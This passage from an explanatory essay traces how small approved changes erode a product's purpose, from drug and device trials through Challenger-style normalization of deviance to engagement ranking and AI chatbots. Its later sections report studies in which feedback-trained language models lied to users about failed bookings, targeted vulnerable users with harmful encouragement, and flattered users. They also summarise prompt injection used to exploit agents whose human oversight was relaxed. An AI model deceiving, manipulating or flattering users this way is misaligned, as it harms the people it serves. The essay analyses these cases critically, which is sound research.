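Studies of registered trials are less prone to that problem, because researchers can look for the results of every trial on the register, published or not. In *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, Beryl and Vach (2011) examined trials registered in the United States between 2000 and 2007 and found results for 63 of the 74 completed trials that met their criteria. To their surprise, the average effect favoured the new treatments. They concluded that biocreep was "not imminent, at least on average."

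A later study from the same group, *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014), suggests that the margins provide little of the protection against degradation. For each of 174 trials, Gladstone and Vach calculated the probability that a treatment that passed was really worse than the standard. If 69 percent of candidates are worse to begin with, the median probability was 56 percent. On average, the trials reduced the share of worse treatments only from 69 to 52 percent. If half of the candidates are worse, which Gladstone and Vach accept may be closer to the truth, the share fell from 50 to 36 percent.

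Drugs seem to have stayed effective mainly because the candidates were about as good as the treatments they were meant to replace. An AI company cannot rely on this if it picks candidate changes for their effect on cost or return visits. The medical studies also average single steps across many fields and do not follow one line of treatments from the first placebo trial to the latest drug, so the average could hide a steady decline in one field.

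Some researchers think particular fields are at risk. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, a review of cardiology trials, raises this concern about stents and heart valves, because manufacturers may test each generation only against the previous one and accept some loss every time. In *A victim of its own progress*, Lev, Borovoi and colleagues (2026) call the risk in migraine prevention "not theoretical", now that several similar drugs compete. They base this on how the trials work, not on a measured decline in any of the drugs. They recommend tying each margin at least partly to the original placebo trials of the comparison drug, so that successive trials share a fixed baseline.

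### Predicate creep in medical devices

Medical devices show more clearly how far a series of small approved changes can go. In the United States, most new moderate-risk devices reach the market through a procedure called 510(k). The manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, known as the predicate. It doesn't have to prove directly that the new device is safe and effective. Once the FDA clears the device, another manufacturer can use it as a predicate. After several rounds, the newest device can be very different from the first. Critics call this predicate creep.

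*Left to Their Own Devices* (Hines, Lurie and colleagues, 2010) traces a cancer test's clearance back to a kit that tests for illegal drugs. The FDA cleared the kit, the Remedi HS Drug Profiling System, in 1995. In 2005 it accepted the kit as the predicate for BioPlex 2200 Medical Decision Support Software, which helps doctors diagnose autoimmune disorders by matching a patient's blood results to a database. In 2008 it accepted the BioPlex software as the predicate for the Pathwork Tissue of Origin Test, which compares gene activity in a tumour of unknown origin with the patterns of 15 common tumours. All three products use a computer program to compare a sample with a database.

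Both comparisons are defensible in a narrow sense, but a wrong answer about a cancer's origin has very different consequences from a wrong answer about drug use. The chain doesn't show that the cancer test was inaccurate. Hines and colleagues, who worked for the advocacy group Public Citizen, say they chose their cases as illustrations, so the example shows how far a chain can go but not how often this happens.

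The FDA now clears many AI devices by comparison with earlier AI devices. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined all 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. The FDA cleared 159 of them through 510(k), and 155 of those had an identifiable main predicate. The median predicate was 2.2 years old. If earlier links in the chain of predicates were about as short, a decade would contain four or five of them. The 155 devices relied on 141 different predicates, of which 91 (64.5 percent) used AI. The other 50 did not, so many AI devices entered the market by comparison with conventional technology.

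Almost all of the predicates, 137 out of 141, had themselves been cleared through 510(k) by comparison with an earlier device. These figures show that AI devices have plenty of opportunity for predicate creep, but not whether any device has become worse. Outsiders would find that hard to check, because only 49 of the 168 public summaries reported both sensitivity (the share of real cases a device detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly identifies as healthy). Nobody can add up the losses along a chain of devices without such figures for each one.

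Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023), in *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, say that laboratory and other non-clinical testing controls the risk of small-scale creep in most cases. They also traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot, and found 50 different devices in 15 FDA product categories, starting with general instruments for keyhole surgery and ending with a computer-controlled system. They point out that a manufacturer can make a large jump by combining features of several well-understood devices.

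Interactions matter here because a manufacturer can compare different features of one device with different predicates. The ASR XL, a metal-on-metal hip implant, reached the market this way. According to an earlier study by Ardaugh and colleagues, which Lefkovich and Rothenberg summarize, it combined three features that the FDA had accepted in other devices. Since each feature had a record of safe use, the implant went on sale without clinical testing. It shed particles, and the manufacturer had to recall it. The recall does not prove that the combination was at fault, because one of the features might have failed in this design regardless of the others. A clinical trial of the whole implant could have found the problem in either case. Some AI devices also cite more than one predicate, as did 29 of the 155 with a known predicate in 2024.

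## How working practice comes loose from written rules

A launch review can catch a harmful change only if people carry out the checks that the rules prescribe. Over time they may shorten a check, waive it for one release, or run it and disregard the result. Safety researchers have studied this problem in the armed forces, spaceflight and industry, mostly by working backwards from accidents. Their four best-known accounts come from Scott Snook, Diane Vaughan, Jens Rasmussen and Sidney Dekker. These accounts differ on what changes, why it changes, and whether anyone breaks a rule, though people often treat them as one idea.

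### Snook: units that stop following the same rules

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters patrolling a no-fly zone over northern Iraq shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters, killing 26 people, according to GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review for Congress of the military investigations. The fighter pilots mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar and command station, was controlling both flights. But the helicopter crews were on a different radio frequency from the fighters and were sending the identification code for flights outside the zone, as Army crews there routinely did. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a set of course notes on industrial safety, adds that the equipment for recognizing friendly aircraft partly failed and that US forces in the zone coordinated poorly with each other.

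Snook, a former military engineer, explained the accident in *Friendly Fire* (2000) by what he called practical drift, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure." It has four stages:

1. Planners write rules for the worst case, in which every unit depends closely on the others. Nobody wants the blame for a lax rule, so they include too much.
2. The units start work under these rules. Emergencies are rare and the units hardly need each other from day to day, so much of the procedure seems pointless.
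3. Each unit finds a quicker way to do its own job. Nothing goes wrong, and the shortcut becomes a habit. Safeguards that need every unit to follow the same procedure no longer work, but on a normal day nobody needs them.
4. Something unusual happens, and the units must suddenly act together. Each assumes that the others are following the written rules, although it often ignores them itself.

Snook placed these stages in a matrix, which *Toward a Theory of Practical Drift in Teams* (Bisbey, 2014) explains cell by cell. One axis is how much the units depend on each other, and the other is whether people act according to the rules or the task in front of them.

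| | People follow the rules | People follow the task |
|---|---|---|
| **Units depend closely on each other** | 1. Design (stable) | 4. Failure (unstable) |
| **Units work mostly apart** | 2. Rules in daily use (unstable) | 3. Local practice (stable) |

A cell is stable when the way people act suits how much the units depend on each other. Local practice meets this condition, so people feel no pressure to change it even though the safeguards have gone. People easily become confident at this stage. Eflein's *A Case Study of Rules of Engagement in Joint Operations* quotes the Air Force Secretary as saying in 1993 that flights in support of UN peacekeeping required no special training and that "Pre-mission briefings are sufficient."

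Organizations usually respond to an accident by adding rules. Bisbey points out that this widens the gap between the written procedure and what the work requires, so the cycle starts again.

Something similar could happen between product teams. Suppose an AI company requires each team to test its change together with every other change due that month. Most changes don't affect each other, so the joint test finds nothing for a year and the teams stop running it. Then a memory feature and a more supportive tone ship in the same week, and each team assumes the other ran the joint test.

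The evidence for Snook's theory of practical drift is thin. Bisbey found almost no direct research on it, and what researchers knew came from studying accidents. These accidents show how drift can lead to disaster, but not how many organizations drift for years without one.

### Vaughan: exceptions that become the standard

The space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. According to *Rasmussen and practical drift*, O-rings had been damaged on 14 of the 24 earlier flights, although the design called for no joint failures. NASA's engineers tracked the damage, and because it never led to an accident, people came to feel that it wasn't dangerous. Managers approved formal waivers. Launch day was unusually cold, and the seals performed worse than before.

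Vaughan, a sociologist, studied the decision in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) and called the process normalization of deviance. An anomaly appears, engineers assess it, managers accept it, and the accepted level becomes the standard for judging the next anomaly. The baseline that moves here is a group's idea of what is acceptable rather than a product's test score. Eventually the people involved no longer recognize when they are departing from their own rules.

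The safe flights were much weaker evidence than they seemed. If O-ring damage destroyed a shuttle one time in ten, there would still be a 23 percent chance of fourteen damaged flights in a row all returning safely. The flights also provided little evidence about a launch in colder weather than any before.

Nobody had approved the Black Hawk crews' habits, but NASA's managers had signed the shuttle waivers. An auditor comparing practice with the written procedure would have noticed that the helicopters were using the wrong code, but might have found the shuttle's paperwork in order.

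The pattern appeared again before NASA lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003. Foam had broken off the fuel tank and damaged the shuttle on earlier flights, which the design requirements did not allow. NASA treated this as a maintenance issue rather than a threat to the flight.

### Rasmussen and Dekker: pressure and ordinary success

Rasmussen's 1997 model explains why departures from written rules tend to go in one direction. In the model, an organization moves within three boundaries. If it crosses the economic boundary, it goes out of business. If it crosses the workload boundary, its staff have more work than they can manage. If it crosses the safety boundary, accidents happen. Managers cut costs to move away from the economic boundary, and workers save effort to move away from the workload boundary. Both pressures move the organization toward the safety boundary unless something counteracts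 them.

Some boundaries are also easier to see than others. A company sees its costs every month, and tired employees complain. But accidents are rare, so people have little information about where the safety boundary lies, which can move when the technology or the organization changes. An AI product's purpose can be just as hard to see.

Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) shifted attention from broken components to how whole systems work. On this view, drift is a by-product of people adapting sensibly to their circumstances, so an investigator who looks for a faulty part or a careless employee may find neither. *The Anatomy of Drift*, from the Maritime Safety Innovation Lab, concludes that organizations should study the pressures and adaptations that make drift a successful strategy for employees until it fails the organization.

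| Account | What changes | What causes the change | What happens to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snook | Each unit's daily practice | Worst-case rules don't suit ordinary days | They stay on paper, and units ignore them locally |
| Vaughan | What a group considers acceptable | Earlier exceptions did no visible harm | Managers waive or reinterpret them |
| Rasmussen | How close the organization is to an accident | Pressure to save money and effort | People may bend them or keep them |
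| Dekker | The whole system, in small sensible steps | Normal adaptation that seems to succeed | Breaking them is a poor sign of danger |

Dekker warned in 2004 against reading too much into broken rules, because good safety outcomes may follow as many departures from procedure as accidents do. Investigators look for departures after an accident, and hindsight makes the ones they find look like causes. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel goes further and argues that drift is normally "a drift to success", because people gradually learn how to handle uncertainty.

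This is a serious objection to measuring drift by counting skipped steps. Some steps deserve to be skipped, and a company can tell which departures matter only by comparing them with uneventful work, as airlines do by observing normal flights. *Rasmussen and practical drift* replies that broken rules are only one part of the process, which also includes changes in how people see risk and what they prioritize. That is true, but those changes are even harder to measure than skipped steps.

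### Whether checkers notice gradual change

Vaughan's account suggests that people who check others' work will accept a bad result more readily if it arrives in small steps. Gino and Bazerman (2009) tested this in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*. They showed 76 people photographs of a jar of pennies, each with an estimate of the money inside, and asked them to approve or reject each estimate. To approve one, participants had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

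The jar always held about $10. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and then jumped to about $14. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached the same $14. In the last six rounds, both groups judged identical estimates. Participants who had seen the gradual rise approved 52 percent of them, compared with 24 percent for those who had seen the sudden jump.

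Participants earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but each approval had a one-in-ten chance of being checked, with a $5 penalty if the estimate was inflated. Approving an inflated $14 estimate therefore earned 56 cents and cost an average of 50 cents in penalties, so participants had almost nothing to gain by approving it.

Three further experiments reported the same pattern under different conditions:

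- In the second, 74 people switched from approving estimates to making their own. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, against $10.23 in the other group, which suggests that their own sense of the right amount had shifted.
- In the third, with 148 people, some participants received a fixed fee and gained nothing by approving. They still approved 31 percent of the inflated estimates after a gradual rise and 16 percent after a jump.
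- In the fourth, 65 people earned a dollar for every correct judgement. Approvals fell to 19 percent and 3 percent.

Even if the results are accepted as reported, the design allows a simpler explanation. The group that saw a jump may just have had more practice at recognizing $10, because it had first seen ten accurate estimates while the other group had seen only one.

But the results are no longer safe to rely on. In February 2025 Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's collaborators report who handled the data, that a direct replication he took part in did not confirm the original result of one of the studies. He no longer stands by the paper's claims. The site records that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four experiments and that Bazerman never had the raw data. FORRT's *FLoRA Replication Atlas*, a database of replication attempts, lists one failed attempt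 for the paper and no successful ones.

Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in May 2025 (GBH News, *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties*, 2025). According to Particle.news' *Harvard Revokes Francesca Gino's Tenure Over Data Manipulation Allegations*, an internal investigation concluded that she had manipulated data in at least four studies between 2012 and 2020. The 2009 paper falls outside that period. Gino told Byrne (*After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence*, 2025) that she had committed no academic misconduct.

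Evidence is mixed on whether people's own dishonesty develops gradually. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes an experiment in which people cheated at twice the rate when the opportunities grew gradually. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior—We Jump Head First*, reports four experiments that contradict the idea that people slide gradually into corruption. None of these experiments tested people who check others' work.

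Nobody has reliably shown that reviewers are more tolerant of gradual change. But if a company compares each release only with the one before, even a perfectly alert reviewer would miss losses that build up across releases.

### Skipped checks in software and AI

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes and recommends an essay in which the security researcher Johann Rehberger applies Vaughan's idea to AI. Language models don't follow instructions consistently, and an attacker can make them less reliable by hiding instructions in a web page or email that they read, a technique called prompt injection. Yet companies increasingly let model output trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, they become less careful or skip human oversight. Rehberger argues that they are mistaking the absence of a successful attack for security.

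Suppose an AI agent has handled 1,000 emails without doing any harm. An agent that does harm on 0.3 percent of emails would still produce that record about one time in twenty. If the company then lets such an agent handle a million emails a day, it would take 3,000 harmful actions a day. The calculation also assumes that future emails will be like past ones, which is false once someone writes emails to attack the agent.

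Willison's extract makes this argument by analogy and gives no count of companies that have dropped a check. The analogy is also imperfect, because NASA had a written standard that the O-rings failed to meet, while a company that never required a person to approve an agent's actions has no rule of its own to depart from. Reducing oversight can be right if the model has become more reliable, but the company needs to show this by measuring the agent's errors, including under attack, since a year without incidents is weak evidence.

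Luu's *Normalization of deviance* describes two cases in which people at ordinary software companies skipped checks. In one, a developer was sure that a new configuration was correct and pushed it although it had failed its tests. It then failed on the small group of machines that receive changes first, and the developer overrode the rule against going further. The configuration was correct, but it exposed a hidden fault in other software. In the other case, somebody saw a database service slowing down and sent a fix to every machine at once, to spare customers the delay of a staged release. The fix caused a global outage.

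A check can also come to catch fewer faults while everyone still runs it. Luu describes a popular tool that reruns unreliable tests. Engineers from three companies guessed that it reported a failure if any run failed, but in practice companies use it to report a pass if any run passes. A fault that shows up in half of all runs would get through 50 percent of the time with a single run, and 88 percent if the test gets three attempts. Tests of AI models are especially prone to this problem because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

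New employees do not necessarily correct such habits. The programmer Julia Evans described to Luu a pattern in which a newcomer is shocked by some practice, hears that everyone knows and is concerned, gets used to it, and later gives the next shocked newcomer the same answer. Luu's stories are mostly anonymous and come from personal experience and conversations, so they illustrate the mechanism but do not show how common it is.

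The public record on AI releases is thinner. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that flattered users, although some of its expert testers had doubts. This resembles Vaughan's case more than Snook's, because the testers did their job and the company gave more weight to other evidence. But a single decision does not show that the company's standard had been slipping.

### From loosened rules to a replaced purpose

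Loosening a rule is different from replacing a purpose. NASA still wanted to bring its crews home, and nobody there could count the loss of Challenger as a success. When an organization has replaced its purpose, it counts failures as successes in its own figures, as happens when customers give up on the support chatbot.

A company can also break many rules and still serve its purpose well. Incremental goal displacement requires each decision to pass a local test. Snook's practical drift does not meet that definition because his units skip the tests. Vaughan's waivers come closer to meeting it because managers reviewed and approved them.

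Loosened rules can still contribute to an accident, partly because people may find other uses for breaking them. The cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground off the Italian island of Giglio in 2012, killing 32 people, after its captain left the standard course to pass close to the shore. Such "ship's salutes" were common. According to a criminal suit that *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes, the company's directors promoted them as "a convenient, effective marketing tool", and the island's mayor had thanked another captain for the spectacle. If the suit is right, the company had a commercial reason to keep a practice that endangered its passengers.

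More importantly for an AI product, a written rule may be the only reason reviewers consider the product's purpose before a launch. Suppose a company promises that its chatbot will solve customers' problems, and its rules require staff to read 200 conversations a month and judge in how many the chatbot did so. The figure is normally about 70 percent. In a busy month, staff read only 50 conversations. A fall to 60 percent would be about three standard errors in a sample of 200, which is hard to miss, but only about one and a half in a sample of 50, which a manager could reasonably put down to chance. After several months in which the smaller samples show nothing clear, the company stops the reading altogether.

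The reviewers now have only response time and cost to judge releases by. Each later release can pass the remaining checks while the chatbot solves fewer problems, although nobody decided that speed mattered more than solving them. Bringing back the monthly reading would reveal the loss, but by then the teams would have targets based on speed and might have come to believe in them. Bentley's chess players similarly kept favouring the material count after they no longer had a boss to impress.

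## How training and ranking build a metric into an AI product

At the employment agency Blau studied, counting interviews changed the service only by changing how officials behaved. An official who thought the count misleading could ignore it and accept a worse rating. In an AI product, engineers can also feed a metric directly into the software that trains the model or decides what users see, which then selects for whatever raises the metric. Managers may also set targets by the same metric, in which case it influences both what teams build and how the product behaves.

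Managers can drop a target in an afternoon, but a model trained to meet it will keep behaving as before until engineers retrain or replace it.

### From a thumbs-up to a changed product

The process is a loop:

1. Users react to the product. They click a thumbs-up, write a comment, or come back the next day.
2. Engineers turn the reactions into a score. In a chatbot, the score can become part of the reward signal. In a social media feed, engineers set ranking weights, which determine how much each like or comment adds to a post's score.
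3. The product changes. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and ranking moves high-scoring posts up the feed.
4. Users react to the changed product, and their reactions provide the data for the next round.

A ranking system only reorders what people have already written, and engineers can change a weight and see the new order almost at once. Training has a broader effect because it also changes how the model answers questions that nobody has rated.

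The fourth step can distort the data. The company collects reactions only to what the current version produces, and only from people who still use it. If a chatbot becomes more flattering and the users who dislike flattery leave, the remaining users' ratings will make flattery look more popular than it was.

### Three equal steps

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether a business plan is ready to show to investors. The chatbot could give a candid answer, explaining that the sales forecast is unrealistic, or a flattering one, praising the plan and mentioning the forecast in passing. The company gives each answer a main reward, based on trained raters' judgments of how useful it is, and a second score that predicts whether the user will approve. The candid answer gets 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on approval, and the flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9.

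The company first trains only on the main reward, then shifts weight from it to approval in steps of 0.1. At an approval weight of 0.1, for example, the candid answer scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.76.

| Weight on approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer | Lead of the candid answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | +0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | +0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.66 | +0.06 |
| 0.3 | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 |

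Each step cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.07, but the order reverses only at the third step, when the weight passes 2/7 (about 0.29). A reviewer who checks only which answer scores higher would see no change after the first two steps. The team proposing the third step could truthfully say that two identical changes had done no harm.

The example also shows a weakness in the rough test for a single bad decision, which is to check whether undoing one change restores the product's purpose. Undoing any one of these three steps would put the candid answer back in front, so the test can't identify which one is to blame. The candid answer would then lead by 0.06, and one more small change could remove that lead. A company that recorded the lead as well as the winner would have had a warning at the first step, which cut the lead by about a third.

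A real chatbot answers many kinds of question, and the weight on approval at which the flattering answer wins varies among them. Suppose the flattering answer always leads by 0.5 on approval, while the candid answer's lead on the main reward is spread evenly between 0 and 0.5. The flattering answer would then win on 11 percent of questions at a weight of 0.1, 25 percent at 0.2 and 43 percent at 0.3. It would win first on questions where the two answers score almost equally on the main reward. Tests that consist mostly of questions with a clearly better answer would therefore detect the change late.

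The loop can also reverse the ranking while the weights stay the same. At a weight of 0.25, the candid answer scores 0.70 and the flattering answer scores 0.675. If users who value candour leave and the candid answer's approval score falls below 0.3, the flattering answer ranks first.

Actual training is less abrupt than the table suggests. It gradually makes the higher-scoring answer more likely, so a difference of 0.01 might have little effect at first. The example also assumes that approval and usefulness conflict. When users approve of the more useful answer, giving approval more weight does no damage and may correct raters' mistakes.

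### Feeds that ranked posts by engagement

Social media companies used this kind of weighting well before chatbots became popular. In 2017, Facebook worried that people were posting and talking to each other less on the site. Its ranking formula began to count an emoji reaction to a post, such as "love" or "angry", as five likes, according to internal documents described in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021). The company reasoned that choosing an emoji takes more effort than clicking "like", so the post must have made a stronger impression. A staff member warned that this might favour controversial posts. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxic content or low-quality news.

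Facebook lowered the weight in stages. In 2018 it cut the weight of every emoji reaction to four likes. Staff proposed different weights for different emotions in 2019, but the company held back because "the voice of caution won out," as one of them later wrote. In 2020 Facebook cut the weight of every emoji reaction to one and a half likes, and in September of that year it set the weight of the angry reaction to zero. After that, users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, and according to one document, their level of activity was unaffected.

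An average over all posts would have hidden the problem, because the harm came from angry reactions concentrated on particular posts. Merrill and Oremus report that users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week, compared with 63 billion likes. Even with each one counted as four likes, the angry reactions carried less than 3 percent as much total weight as the likes.

Other parts of the formula weakened the safeguards. Facebook could demote a suspect post by halving its score, which was enough for an average post with a few hundred points. But the formula had no upper limit, and some posts scored as high as a billion, so they stayed at the top of the feed even after Facebook halved their scores.

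Facebook's case is evidence of how long a company can keep a harmful weight after its own staff have questioned it. The company seems to have gained little from waiting, since removing the weight did not reduce activity. The case is weaker evidence of incremental displacement, because the largest change came first and the small steps were part of the correction.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Twitter's engagement-based ranking gives people what they want. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 US users. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that the ranking would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants read the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see more like them.

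On average, users rated the tweets that Twitter's ranking picked slightly higher (0.06 SD), but they rated the political tweets it picked lower (0.18 SD). The ranked tweets also expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility toward the other political side (0.24 SD). In Twitter's own experiments, people had spent more time on the site with engagement ranking. A launch review based only on time spent would therefore have approved a system that gave people political tweets they valued less.

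Asking users what they want may not be a complete remedy. Milli and colleagues also reordered each person's tweets by that person's stated preferences. The result was less angry and less partisan, but mainly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility toward the reader's own. Hostility toward the other side was about as common as before. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked by the engagement ranking, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The study also covers a single moment, so it can't show how the feed changed over the years. In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) studied 715 US users of X, formerly Twitter. They describe engagement as at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold.

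### Models trained for approval, sales and votes

Unlike a feed, which can only promote an angry post that somebody has written, a language model can produce whatever its reward signal favours. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) describe an early test of what this might lead to. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to be safe, and trained it further over several rounds. In each round, the model talked to simulated users played by a second language model. The second model gave each conversation a rating that stood in for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and training made the approved behaviour more likely.

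The four settings produced different failures, within a few rounds:

- In therapy-style conversations, the model encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence.
- As a booking assistant, it hit a technical error that users couldn't see. It told them the booking had gone through, or tried to talk them out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, it left out the risks.
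- On political questions, it agreed with the user's views however extreme they were.

Every simulated user in these runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with only 2 percent of users who would reward it. The model learned to recognize these vulnerable users from background details and encouraged harmful behaviour in them, while giving the other 98 percent appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36 percent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user.

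The usual checks did not help much. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed, and when 2 percent of users were vulnerable, they did not differ from the original model's. Mixing in safety examples, up to 75 percent of the training data, reduced the harm only slightly but improved the test scores. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from lying about completed bookings, but the model then steered users away from booking, which is harder to detect.

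The users were all simulated and designed to be exploitable, and the model is tiny by current standards. The experiment does not measure how often commercial training goes wrong, but it shows that a reward based on approval can override earlier safety training, and that the damage can be confined to a few users.

Other reward signals can have similar effects. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, that wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. The researchers instructed the models to stay truthful throughout. Simulated audiences of 20 characters chose between pairs of texts, and training reinforced the winning ones. In one version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The researchers then matched each trained model against its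 original version and used GPT-4o to look for harmful content.

The abstract reports large relative increases, such as 188.6 percent more disinformation on social media, and in places it pairs a gain from one model with a harm from another. The table groups the results by model, using the version of each model that was trained on comments.

| Task and model | Contests won against the original | Type of harm | Share of texts before | Share after |
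|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Most of the increases are small in absolute terms, and in one case disinformation fell. In sales, Qwen misrepresented products more often but won hardly any more contests. The examples are also mundane, such as a pitch claiming that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description did not mention.

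Llama's small increase in the sales task means about 3,200 more misleading pitches per million, and a launch review that sampled a few hundred would probably miss them. The sales gain also held with real people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons. An A/B test could well have detected that advantage and supported the launch.

### Whether people reward flattery

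The candid answer in the worked example loses only because users approve of flattery much more. The best evidence that people prefer flattery comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models and found that, on average, they endorsed what a user had done or planned to do 49 percent more often than people did. Some of the test questions were posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they were in the wrong. The models sided with the user in 51 percent of these posts, although the community had judged the user to be wrong in all of them. The tests ran between March and August 2025, so the results do not cover the newest models.

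They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in total. In the most realistic one, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Half of them got a version that supported their actions, and the other half got one that disapproved. Compared with the second group, those who received support:

- rated the answers 9 percent higher in quality;
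- said they were 13 percent more likely to use the chatbot for similar questions again;
- felt 25 percent more strongly that they had been in the right;
- were 10 percent less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship.

A company would see the first two results in its ratings and return visits, but not the other two. Many users described the supportive chatbot as "objective" or "fair", so they couldn't easily correct for the flattery.

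The comparison probably exaggerates the advantage of flattery over candour. Cheng and colleagues told the disapproving chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A tactful answer that recognized the user's reasons while pointing out a mistake might have been more popular. They acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and say people often took neutral answers as approval. They also asked people whether they would return, but did not observe whether they did.

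The measured preference is also much smaller than the one in the worked example. If the candid answer scored 0.60 on approval and the flattering one 0.65, roughly the 9 percent difference in the experiment, the flattering answer would score higher overall only if the weight on approval were above 0.8. That assumes the candid answer scores 0.2 higher on the main reward. If it scored only 0.01 higher, a weight of about 0.17 would be enough. Personal advice seems especially exposed to this problem because there is often no correct answer for raters to check against, and the two answers may score almost the same on the main reward.

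### How current models balance warmth and the task

Developers can train against these tendencies, and recent results suggest they have had some success. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) presents a benchmark that tests whether models substitute warmth for practical help. Ariel and Laban call this goal displacement, applying the sociologists' term to a single answer.

One example is a user who has just lost a job, has two months of savings and asks what to do first. A good answer may be sympathetic, but it also tells the user to claim unemployment benefit that day and work out monthly spending. A displaced answer offers comfort and leaves out the practical steps or buries them. To tell the two apart, raters ignore every purely supportive sentence and judge whether the rest is still a complete reply.

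The benchmark has 230 scenarios, including 130 traps in which a fact such as a missed deadline makes the obvious answer wrong. In half of the traps, the user is also distressed. The two researchers scored 4,134 answers from 18 models without knowing which model wrote each answer. Six of the seven leading models failed at most one of the 130 traps. The exception was GPT-4o, the oldest of OpenAI's larger models in the test, which failed 17.0 percent. Its successor GPT-5.4 failed none. Among the smaller commercial models, the failure rate fell from 32.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 2.3 percent for GPT-5.4-mini. Small open models did worse, and Llama 3 8B failed 37.7 percent.

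Another 35 scenarios test for the opposite mistake, solving problems when the user only wants comfort. The leading models made this mistake in 8.2 percent of cases, and DeepSeek-V3, which had failed none of the traps, made it in 22.9 percent. A company that trained only against excessive warmth could miss this problem or make it worse.

The benchmark also provides evidence that preference training is not always to blame. OLMo-2 is a family of open models whose developers publish a version from each stage of training. The 7-billion-parameter model failed 52.3 percent of the traps that involve a distressed user, both before and after it learned from example answers. After training on preferences between pairs of answers, it failed 13.8 percent. AI judges did most of the scoring, and these figures cover only one family of models. Still, the result fits the worked example, where adding weight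 to a score does harm only if that score favours the worse answer.

A good score on the traps does not rule out flattery, because a model can praise a bad plan and still list the right steps. In a separate test of 80 answers to complicated questions that put little social pressure on the model, two human raters found flattery in 28 and displacement in 6, and only 3 had both. The benchmark also covers only first replies, in English, to scenarios the researchers wrote. A company that relied on it alone could miss a chatbot that starts with sound advice but becomes more agreeable over a long conversation, or one that flatters more with each release while still giving the practical steps.

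## ChatGPT, 2023 to 2026: return visits and flattery

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it had little experience selling to the public. Three years later the chatbot had more than 800 million weekly users, and the company closely tracked how often they came back. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that flattered people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days.

Two accounts cover most of these events. OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), appeared a week after the April release. Hill and Valentino-DeVries's New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. The accounts agree on the outline of the release but differ on details that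 matter for judging whether it was a single mistake or part of a longer drift.

### Counting return visits

OpenAI used to judge its demonstrations mainly by whether they impressed people. Nick Turley, now the head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. He recalled that this was controversial because some colleagues didn't see why usage mattered.

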